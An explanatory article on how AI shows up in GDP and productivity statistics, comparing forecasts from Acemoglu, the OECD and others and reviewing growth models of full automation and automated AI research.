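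Data centres also produce AI services once they are running, and this output could become more important than their construction. Carpinelli and colleagues find that cloud companies advertise a rack like the one above for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, against running costs of about $0.2 million. At those prices a fully used rack pays for itself within about a year, and annual sales of AI services would be of the same order as spending on data centres. Large customers negotiate discounts, so actual revenue is probably lower. The services add to GDP directly only when they are sold to final users, such as consumers with a chatbot subscription, foreign customers or the government. When a car maker buys them, GDP rises only if the car maker produces more as a result.

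### AI output that GDP does not show

The car maker's case matters for the larger claim that the AI industry is growing extraordinarily fast and the statistics don't capture it. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to measure American AI production directly. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works for an institute at the AI company Anthropic, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

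One estimate of spending on AI computing multiplies the hours of chip time that AI data centres' electricity could power by the cost of renting the chips. On this basis, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Each dollar also bought more AI. The price of a model's output at a given level of performance fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold, but newer models' answers grew about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price of an answer fell about 16-fold a year.

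In 2025, spending rose 2.4-fold and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so the quantity of AI answers rose about 39-fold. For training new models, Korinek and McKelvey assumed that better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective every year, which gives a rise of about sevenfold. Little data exists on how companies divide their computing between the two uses, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an even split. The average rise is about 23-fold, in line with their headline figure of more than 2,000% growth a year.

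Such growth can leave GDP almost unchanged. A law firm might pay $1,000 a month for AI and earn $1 million in fees. If the provider then supplies 16 times as much AI for the same $1,000, its real output rises 16-fold, but so does the quantity of AI the firm uses. The two changes cancel out unless the firm serves more clients or does better work. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that their price adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. A 16-fold fall in the price of an answer helps a customer who needs many answers much more than a customer who needs only one.

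Korinek and McKelvey's figures are better evidence of how fast the AI industry is improving than of how much richer it has made anyone. Their paper *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) estimates the industry's nominal output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of American GDP.

### Productivity since 2022

American labour productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% a year in the 2010s. The acceleration came too early for AI to explain it. ChatGPT, which introduced most people to generative AI, was released in late 2022, and spending on AI was still tiny compared with the economy when productivity began to speed up. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, points instead to the pandemic, when Americans started many more businesses and changed jobs more often. The timing of those changes fits the acceleration better, and workers may have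 ended up in firms that made better use of them.

Carollo and colleagues see only a small effect of AI so far and also think the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier causes, but they expect large and persistent effects eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%, only a little above the rate since 2022. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth was unusually slow in the 2010s, so part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

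AI use and AI spending have multiplied since 2022, but productivity growth has stayed roughly level, which suggests that AI is not yet the main cause of the faster growth. AI may still have added a few tenths of a point in 2025 and 2026, offset by the fading effects of the pandemic. Syverson thinks that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

Productivity statistics are not precise enough to show whether AI is already raising growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated productivity growth over the year at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), but its December revision changed that figure by 0.3 points. That is more than the 0.2 points that Arnon projects for generative AI at its peak in 2032.

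### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids some of these problems, because a cause that affected the whole economy equally should not raise productivity more in the industries that use AI most. Syverson calculated how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25. An industry's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. He compared the change in contribution with the share of companies using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, giving more weight to companies with more employees. Information, finance and professional services had the highest adoption, and mining, construction, hotels and restaurants had the lowest.

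Productivity sped up more in industries that used more AI, but the link is weak enough that chance could explain it. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity improved a lot although few retailers use AI. When Syverson leaves retail out, the correlation more than doubles and chance becomes a much less likely explanation. He warns that dropping an inconvenient observation is poor statistics, and there is a good reason to keep retail. It was also among the biggest winners from ordinary information technology in the boom of 1995–2004, so its recent gains suggest that something other than generative AI can raise productivity on a large scale.

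Even a strong correlation would leave doubts about whether AI was the cause. The later period starts three years before ChatGPT, so it includes gains that generative AI cannot have caused. The industries that adopted AI first also employ people who work at computers, and they probably gained most from cloud software and remote work. Goldman Sachs (2025) found that technology and related fields such as scientific research and consulting had contributed far more to productivity growth than other industries over the previous five years, and thought AI was probably part of the reason in the technology industry. Manufacturing output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. One would expect this pattern if AI were helping, but the technology industry also led productivity growth in the 1990s, before generative AI existed.

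### Why faster tasks do not yet add up to faster growth

Syverson finds a few case studies convincing evidence that AI has raised productivity in particular businesses. These gains are much smaller in the national figures. Suppose that AI cuts the time a certain kind of task takes by 30%, that the task takes up a tenth of workers' week, and that 13% of workers use AI every day, as Baily and colleagues reported for the end of 2025. The time saved is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.4% of all working hours. If the gain built up over three years, it would add a little over 0.1 points a year to productivity growth, too little to detect in the official data.

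Adoption surveys make the calculation harder because many of them count a firm as a user whether it relies on AI all day or tried it once. The Census Bureau counted users this way when it found that about 17% of firms used AI in March 2026. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argues that researchers also need to know what firms use AI for and how their workers use it.

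Programming is the best place to look for large gains, since AI does more of that work than almost any other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from the business school MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. Making software also involves deciding what to build, checking and testing the code, and fixing what breaks. If writing code took a quarter of the time needed for a release, and AI reduced that time to zero, a team could produce only a third more releases (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33).

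The lack of extra downloads suggests that even the 30% overstates the benefit to users, because few people may want the additional programs. This reasoning applies less to software that a company writes for its own use, which nobody downloads from a public site. Statisticians value such software by what it cost to write, so if the same programmers write twice as much of it, the company may show no gain in output until the software improves the rest of the business.

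There is also little sign that firms have used the time saved to cut staff. Syverson cites several early studies, including *Firm Data on AI* (2026) by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, as evidence that AI has so far had very little effect on employment. If AI has hardly changed hours worked, any productivity gain must appear as extra output, and the evidence from software suggests that output has risen much less than activity.

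### What a J-curve would hide

The productivity J-curve is a more hopeful explanation of the same facts. If companies are still reorganising around AI, the official figures leave out the value of that work, and we should expect small early gains even from a technology that will later matter a great deal.

Measured growth falls short of actual growth only when uncounted investment is rising. In an economy of about $30 trillion, companies would have to increase uncounted investment by about $150 billion to hide half a point of productivity growth for one year, and by another $150 billion to hide it again the next year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing rose by about $129 billion in 2025. Roughly half of that went into training and research, which the national accounts can already count as investment. As a rough calculation, if companies matched every dollar of the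 other half with a dollar of their own uncounted investment, the J-curve would have hidden about 0.2 points of growth.

Estimates for computer hardware suggest that the uncounted effort could be nearer ten dollars for each dollar of equipment. Measured growth would then be about 2 points too low, but only if companies had shifted an extra 2% of the country's output into reorganising around AI in a single year. This is hard to believe when most firms use AI lightly or not at all. An understatement of a few tenths of a point is more plausible, which would matter for the comparison with the 2010s but would not conceal a boom.

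The J-curve also makes fast growth hard to interpret, because measured productivity growth overstates the real gains once companies finish reorganising. A year of 3% growth could mean that AI is making the economy more efficient, that earlier investment is paying off, or that something unrelated to AI has changed. Slow growth could likewise come from useful reorganisation or from AI projects that fail.

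Better evidence will come from following individual companies for several years. In Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study of computers, the full gains took five to seven years to appear. Companies that adopted generative AI in 2023 will reach that point between 2028 and 2030.

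## How large an effect do economists expect over ten years?

Economists cannot yet measure how much AI adds to growth from productivity statistics, so they have tried to predict its effect from the tasks it speeds up. Most forecasts for the next decade are between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. The low end would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, while the high end would double the American productivity growth of the 2010s. Most forecasters use the same short formula and disagree mainly about the numbers to put into it.

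### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that delivery accounts for 5% of all costs in an economy, and that better route planning cuts the cost of each delivery by 20%. Companies can then produce everything they produced before with about 1% less labour and capital (0.05 × 0.20), so TFP has risen by about 1%. In general:

**TFP gain ≈ share of costs affected × average cost saving**

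Economists can use the formula without knowing which industries buy from which. In a competitive economy prices reflect costs, so spending on an activity already measures how much labour and capital it uses.

The approximation works well only for small changes. If an activity becomes much cheaper and people don't want much more of it, its share of spending shrinks, and further improvements to it add less to growth. Workers move to activities where productivity grows slowly, such as nursing care, which slows overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested how much such complications change the forecast for AI and found a small difference in most cases, according to *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025).

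### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to generative AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the effect by multiplying four numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace where each of them comes from:

- **Exposed tasks, 19.9% of GDP.** Tyna Eloundou and co-authors went through a database of the tasks that make up each American occupation. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes.
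- **Share of exposed tasks worth automating within ten years, 23%.** Installing AI costs money, and for some tasks the saving is too small to cover it. Maja Svanberg and co-authors studied this for computer vision, which is AI that interprets images, and found that it would pay for itself in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied their figure to all exposed tasks.
- **Saving in labour costs, 27%.** This is the average of two experiments, in which AI saved 40% of the time on professional writing and raised the output of customer-service staff by 14%.
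- **Labour's share of costs in exposed tasks, 57%.** Acemoglu assumed that AI saves wages but not the cost of offices and equipment.

AI would affect 4.6% of the economy (0.199 × 0.23) and cut costs there by about 15% (0.27 × 0.57), so TFP would be 0.7% higher after ten years than without AI. That adds about 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. American TFP grew by more than 0.7% in 2025 alone.

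Acemoglu considered even this estimate too high. In the experiments, people did tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing an unusual illness depends on much more context, and AI would probably save less time there. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

### Changing one factor at a time

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and the labour share of 57% but replaced the other three inputs.

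| Change | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Raise exposed tasks to 60% | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Raise the share worth automating to 50% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| Raise the labour saving to 40% (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.68 |

The share of exposed tasks makes the largest difference. The 60% figure comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and co-authors, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks that workers do. This standard is looser than Eloundou's and probably includes work that AI speeds up only a little, so applying a 40% saving to all of it is generous. If AI saved only 20% on the extra tasks, the estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.46 points a year.

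The change from 23% to 50% is easier to defend, because Acemoglu's 23% reflects what AI cost when Svanberg did the research. If computing costs fall 22% a year, Svanberg's projections imply that about half of the tasks will be worth automating after ten years. If costs fall 50% a year, the share reaches about 80%. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls 97% a year, so even 80% could be too low. But companies also pay to fit AI to their own data and procedures, and those costs fall more slowly.

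Aghion and Bunel get a saving of 40% by including an experiment in which programmers using AI gained 56%. Acemoglu left it out because the programming task was so narrowly defined. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every factor, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

*Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD paper by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, puts AI's contribution to US TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Starting from Acemoglu's numbers, one can reach this range with four changes.

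| Change | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Raise exposed tasks to 35% | 0.35 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| Save 30% of all costs, not just wages | 0.35 × 0.23 × 0.30 | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| Raise adoption to 40% | 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 4.2% | 0.42 |
| Raise exposed tasks to 50% | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 6.0% | 0.60 |

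The OECD team used a model of how industries buy from one another, but simple multiplication gives results close to both ends of the published range. The largest increase in the estimate comes from counting savings on all costs. The team reasoned that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. This is plausible if the company has more work to give someone else, but less so if the desk stays empty.

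The OECD also considered how many companies will use AI instead of which tasks are worth automating. Its slowest scenario follows electricity, which 23% of American companies used ten years after it became practical. The match with Svanberg's figure is a coincidence. The 40% figure comes from computers and the internet. The OECD's broader measure of exposure includes tasks that AI could speed up with extra software built around it.

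TFP growth usually raises labour productivity by a larger amount, because equipment becomes more profitable and companies buy more of it. The OECD team multiplies TFP gains by 1.5 to allow for this, which turns 0.25–0.6 points into 0.4–0.9 points of labour productivity growth a year.

### When AI makes innovation cheaper

The task formula treats AI as a cheaper way of doing existing work, so AI raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Filippo Bontadini, Carol Corrado, Jonathan Haskel and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio add a second effect, which is that companies also use AI to create intangible capital when they write software, design products, run research and plan marketing. They call AI an "innovation in the method of innovation". Hybrid corn is an older example, because it was a method for breeding a better variety for each place where farmers grew it.

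Their model divides the economy into an upstream part, which creates intangible capital, and a downstream part, which uses it to produce goods and services. The upstream part includes research and design departments inside ordinary companies. AI makes TFP grow faster upstream than downstream, and this raises labour productivity in two ways:

- **Production effect.** The upstream part of the economy becomes more productive. The gain is its share of the economy multiplied by its advantage in TFP growth.
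- **Use effect.** Intangible capital becomes cheaper, so companies use more of it. The gain is the share of income that this capital earns, divided by the labour share and multiplied by the same advantage.

Bontadini and colleagues assume that the upstream share of the economy and its share of income are equal. For the United States they set both at 15%, with an advantage of 2.5 points and a labour share of 60%. The production effect is then 0.15 × 2.5 ≈ 0.4 points and the use effect is (0.15/0.60) × 2.5 ≈ 0.6 points, so labour productivity grows 1 point a year faster. For Europe they use an upstream share of 10% and an advantage of 1 point, which raises growth by about 0.3 points a year.

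In this model, AI starts from a better position than steam did. Steam engine production reached about 4% of GDP only in the 1860s, a century after the technology appeared. Software already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, and all intangible investment for 10% to 15%. A productivity gain in such a large part of the economy has a noticeable effect at once.

The weak point of the calculation is the advantage of 2.5 points. TFP in the American software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole between 2012 and 2017, and 4.7 points faster between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point increase in this gap to generative AI, but most of the second period came before ChatGPT, so other causes probably explain much of it. The calculation also applies the software industry's advantage to marketing, design and other research. Price data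 give this some support, since the price of intangible assets as a whole fell 2.5% a year relative to other business output between 2019 and 2022, but those years also came before ChatGPT. If only software, which is 5% of the economy, gained, the American estimate would fall to about 0.3 points.

The model describes a long-run growth rate but not when the economy would reach it. The extra growth lasts as long as the upstream advantage does, so it is closer to a growth effect than Acemoglu's estimate is.

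### The estimates side by side

Forecasts differ in the countries, periods and measures of productivity they cover. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many of them, including work by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and Goldman Sachs, and a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extends the OECD team's estimates to the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. The AI company Anthropic made its own estimate from records of how people use its model Claude, according to *AI Economics* (2026).

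The table gives all these estimates in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth. Where a source published only TFP growth, its figure is multiplied by 1.5, the OECD's factor.

| Forecast | Where | Method | Points a year | Converted from TFP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | Task formula | 0.1 | Yes |
| Arnon | United States | Task formula with gradual adoption | 0.15 | No |
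| IMF economists, over five years | Europe | Task formula | 0.3 | Yes |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Europe | Cheaper innovation | 0.3 | No |
| ECB economists | Euro area | Task formula | 0.4 | Yes |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | United States | Task formula with links between industries | 0.4–0.9 | No |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States and United Kingdom | Same, with faster adoption at the top | 0.4–1.3 | No |
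| Aghion and Bunel | Rich countries | Task formula | 1.0 (0.1–1.9) | Yes |
| Aghion and Bunel | Rich countries | Comparison with electricity and computers | 0.8–1.3 | No |
| Bontadini and colleagues | United States | Cheaper innovation | 1.0 | No |
| Anthropic | United States | Task formula with data on Claude's use | 0.7–1.8 | No |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States | Share of work automated | 1.5 | No |
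| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | United States | 18% gain over ten years plus faster innovation | 2.8 | No |

The table leaves out models in which AI automates nearly all work and growth accelerates.

The estimates are less independent than they look. The IMF economists took Acemoglu's values for exposure, adoption and savings, and Arnon also used Svanberg's 23%, so the low forecasts together are not much stronger evidence than one of them alone. The high forecasts also overlap. Lists of forecasts often include a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in which AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. But its economists assumed that figure in order to study inflation, basing it partly on the Goldman Sachs report and the essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

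Aghion and Bunel's historical comparison does not use the task formula. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electrification of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. Like David's comparison with the dynamo, this one uses technologies that economists already know succeeded, and it assumes that AI will do as well.

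### Objections to the forecasts

Many critics say that the inputs are out of date. In their appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven experiments behind the assumed savings, all run between 2020 and 2023. The customer-service experiment dates from 2020–21, before ChatGPT existed. The ratings of which tasks are exposed to AI also reflect what language models could do in 2023.

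Better models don't automatically produce a much higher forecast, though. If AI saved all the labour in every task that Acemoglu expects companies to automate, TFP would still rise by only 2.6% over ten years (0.199 × 0.23 × 0.57). A large effect requires AI to help with many more tasks, or companies to find it worthwhile much more often. Newer models probably meet both conditions. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) raises the OECD team's American estimate from at most 0.6 points of TFP growth a year to 0.7. The abstract of a later version of the team's work gives a top figure of 0.9, as quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog.

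Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points uses much more recent data than the experiments. But people use Claude for tasks where they expect it to help, so we can learn little from the records about the rest of the economy, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number. Its estimate is good evidence that Acemoglu's inputs are now too low, but weaker evidence of the size of the error.

The task formula also leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that a paper on AI's economic effects should not set aside the effects that may matter most. This is a fair criticism of treating 0.07 points as a forecast for AI as a whole. Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be a lower bound for the same reason.

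How much faster innovation would add to growth is far less clear. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume, rather than estimate, that it adds a full percentage point a year. AI can suggest millions of new materials, as Aghion and Bunel note, but someone still has to make and test them in a laboratory. In medicine, clinical trials alone can take years. Much of the benefit of AI in research could therefore come after the ten years these forecasts cover. Bontadini and colleagues include company research and design in their model but also leave out revolutionary changes in science. Acemoglu adds that some new uses of AI, such as manipulating customers, could increase spending without making anyone better off.

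The opposite objection is that experiments exaggerate the savings in ordinary work. Researchers choose tasks they can define and measure, and these tend to suit AI. Many companies have tried AI but few have got beyond pilot projects, a problem the OECD team acknowledges. The gap between coding activity and software releases also supports this objection.

The OECD team replies that it has allowed for this. The seven experiments found an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the programming studies, and the team assumes 30%. It also argues that other economists understate the gain by treating time saved as if it were extra output. Someone who writes a report in 40% less time can write 67% more reports in a day (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). Converting time saved into extra output in this way raises the average of the seven experiments to about 55%.

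The right figure depends on what companies do with the time they save. A firm that needs the same number of reports saves 40% of their cost. It gets close to the full 67% only if it can use many more reports and the additional ones are worth nearly as much. Demand for most office work probably has limits, so the lower figure seems safer for a forecast. Using 30% is reasonable for the tasks where companies adopt AI, but the forecast also makes the much stronger assumption that 30% holds, on average, across all exposed work at every adopting company. Experiments with volunteers and selected tasks can't test that assumption.

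Acemoglu's estimate is too low because it leaves out research and uses old inputs, while the other estimates are too high because of how their tasks were selected. For the United States, a gain of roughly 0.3 to 1 percentage point a year in labour productivity growth seems easier to defend than the lowest or highest estimate in the table.

### Why the forecasts differ between countries

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives the OECD team's newest estimates of AI's effect on real income per person, covering the member countries and the large emerging economies of the G20. Real income depends on the terms of trade as well as on output. If AI makes a country's imports cheaper, its residents can buy more even when they produce no more themselves.

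In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person in OECD countries. The range falls to 0.03–0.4 points with slower adoption and less capable AI, and rises to 0.2–1.2 points with faster adoption.

| Countries | Points a year, slowest to fastest scenario |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg, Switzerland, United States | 0.4–1.2 |
| India, China (if adoption is high) | 0.4–1.0 |
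| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05–0.25 |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03–0.2 |

These differences are large compared with normal growth. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted by Conversable Economist.

Projected gains differ between countries partly because their mix of industries differs. In the team's basic measure, AI can speed up 52% of tasks in computer services, 48% in finance and 45% in professional services, but 10% to 20% in construction. The projected TFP gain over ten years ranges from about 1% in farming to more than 10% in the industries that gain most. The five most exposed industries produce between 20% and 40% of output in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United States and Luxembourg, but about 10% in Mexico, Türkiye and Indonesia.

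The other cause is how quickly companies adopt AI. The OECD team counts only regular use in a company's main activities, which gives a much lower figure than surveys that include any use. On this measure, about 4% of companies in OECD countries used AI in 2024, ranging from 0.2% in Mexico to 7% in Ireland. The team assumes that adoption in every country follows the same S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off, with some countries further along. Leaders such as Ireland, South Korea, Israel and the United States reach 30% to 60% by 2034, depending on the scenario. Mexico and Colombia reach only 2% to 10% because they are still on the flat early part of the curve.

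A simplified example with two invented countries shows how the causes compare. Both save 30% on the tasks where companies use AI, and neither trades with other countries.

| | Exposed tasks | Rise in adoption over ten years | TFP gain over ten years | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 40 points | 6.0% | 0.90 |
| Country B | 30% | 5 points | 0.45% | 0.07 |
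| B with A's industries | 50% | 5 points | 0.75% | 0.11 |
| B with A's adoption | 30% | 40 points | 3.6% | 0.54 |

Giving country B the industries of country A adds 0.04 points, while giving it A's pace of adoption adds 0.47. When Filippucci and colleagues separate the two causes in their full model, they also find that adoption matters more than industries.

Trade narrows the gap a little. In the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain. Companies may also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. When the team assumed that this learning is strong, the estimated productivity gains tripled in some Latin American countries, but from a very low base.

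The figures for poorer countries are the least certain. Comparable surveys exist only for the United States, Canada, Israel and most of Europe, so the team estimated adoption elsewhere from countries' digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation, which may be related to adoption differently in poorer countries. For India, the team estimated this way that 0.04% of companies used AI in their main activities, while several international surveys found adoption in India and China about 50% above the American level. The team calculated both cases and emphasises the high one, in which adoption is 9.3%. India's place near the top of the country table therefore depends on which surveys are right.

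The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) also predicts smaller gains for the poorest countries. They have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. Weak digital infrastructure, low education levels and a lack of finance hold back adoption.

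## Could AI bring faster growth than any earlier technology?

Most ten-year forecasts put AI's contribution between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, because they assume AI speeds up part of the work people already do. Many people who build AI expect far more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% and beyond. Over fifteen years, growth of 4.7% a year doubles income, and growth of 16.6% a year raises it tenfold.

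No rich country has sustained growth of 10% a year, so the case that AI could bring it rests mainly on theory. That theory is fairly conventional, and economists on both sides use much the same equations.

### If machines could do every task

When capital earns 40% of national income, 1% more machines raise output by only about 0.4%, because there are no extra workers to go with them. If machines could do every task, 1% more machines would raise output by 1%. Investing output in more machines would then produce more output to invest, and a shortage of workers would no longer slow this process.

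Figures from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show how quickly growth could build up. Their example economy invests 20% of its output and owns capital worth 2.5 years of output. Each year 5% of that capital wears out, so the capital stock grows 3% a year (0.20/2.5 − 0.05). Suppose that machines become able to do everything and that each machine also gets 4% more productive every year, roughly the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for tasks that American businesses have already automated.

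| | Output per unit of capital | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 3% | 7% |
| After 18 years | 0.8 | 11% | 15% |
| After 36 years | 1.6 | 27% | 31% |

In this example, the investment rate stays at 20% of output. Growth speeds up because each unit of capital produces more, so investing the same share of output adds more to the stock of machines.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind and concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

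### The idea-production equation

Machines get better because people have ideas. Economists usually describe this with semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from research that people choose to pay for but its long-run pace depends on how fast the research workforce grows. The central equation is:

**new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ**

Q is the stock of existing ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the ideas they produce. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

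Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and φ = −2, following estimates from 2020. Dividing both sides of the equation by Q gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas, q × R/Q³. Each time the stock doubles, it takes eight times as much research to maintain the same growth rate. Research effort has to grow 3% a year for ideas to grow 1% a year, and the number of human researchers cannot grow that fast forever.

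AI could remove this limit, because an economy could buy research effort with its output. Suppose that 1% more ideas make the economy productive enough to pay for η% more research. The growth rate of ideas then rises with the stock of ideas, and speeds up without limit, if

**λ × η > 1 − φ**

The left side is the extra research that new ideas make possible, and the right side is how much harder they make it to find the next ones. With Jones and Tonetti's values, the condition holds only if η is greater than 3. Below 3, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. Above 3, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. Real output cannot become infinite, so something the model leaves out must eventually slow growth.

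The condition is easier to meet within AI research. If researchers make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so η is 1 and the condition becomes λ/(1 − φ) > 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls this ratio r, the returns to research effort, and cites a study by Ho and Whitfill that estimated it from past progress in three areas of AI, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

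If r = 1.5 and λ = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last (2^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.59). But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers at work, so the next one takes only 79% as long. With r = 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and progress would slow. If r stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill estimate and nothing else got in the way, AI research would progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

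Those conditions are hard to meet. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas on, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of chips. An estimate of r from a period when people did the research cannot show whether r will stay above 1 after many more doublings.

### The slowest task

In a 2019 chapter, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the main argument against explosive growth. They accepted that AI could in principle bring a singularity if it automated both production and research. But production and research consist of many tasks, and the ones that are hard to improve hold back the rest.

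How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If it is above one, people buy so much more of whatever gets cheaper that its share of spending grows. If it is below one, tasks are complements, and those that get cheaper take a shrinking share of spending, as in the Baumol effect.

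With an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves like the speed of a journey with several stages. If a stage that takes 5% of the travelling time becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes 95% as long, so its average speed rises by about 5% (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05). Likewise, making tasks worth 5% of the economy infinitely productive raises total output by about 5%. Doing the same for half the economy only doubles output (1/0.5 = 2).

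Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) for any elasticity σ below one and any share s of the economy.

| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 times | 1.05 times | 1.17 times |
| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

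The formula assumes that all the other workers and machines stay where they were. If everyone who used to do the automated half of the work moved to the other half and did it equally well, output would quadruple instead of doubling at an elasticity of 0.5. Retraining programmers as nurses or electricians takes years, so doubling is a better guide to the short run. In both cases the gain is finite and raises the level of output, not its long-run growth rate.

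The gains in the table depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They start from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Computers also give some support to a value below one. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and people use far more computing. But computing has become so cheap that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

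This is good evidence about technologies that took over some tasks and left others to people, but weak evidence about one that could take over all of them. If AI strengthened every weak link at once, the elasticity would hardly matter.

### Growth when automation spreads gradually

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. They had ChatGPT list the tasks that make up American business and estimate when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If companies had kept improving their machines but automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the TFP growth that followed.

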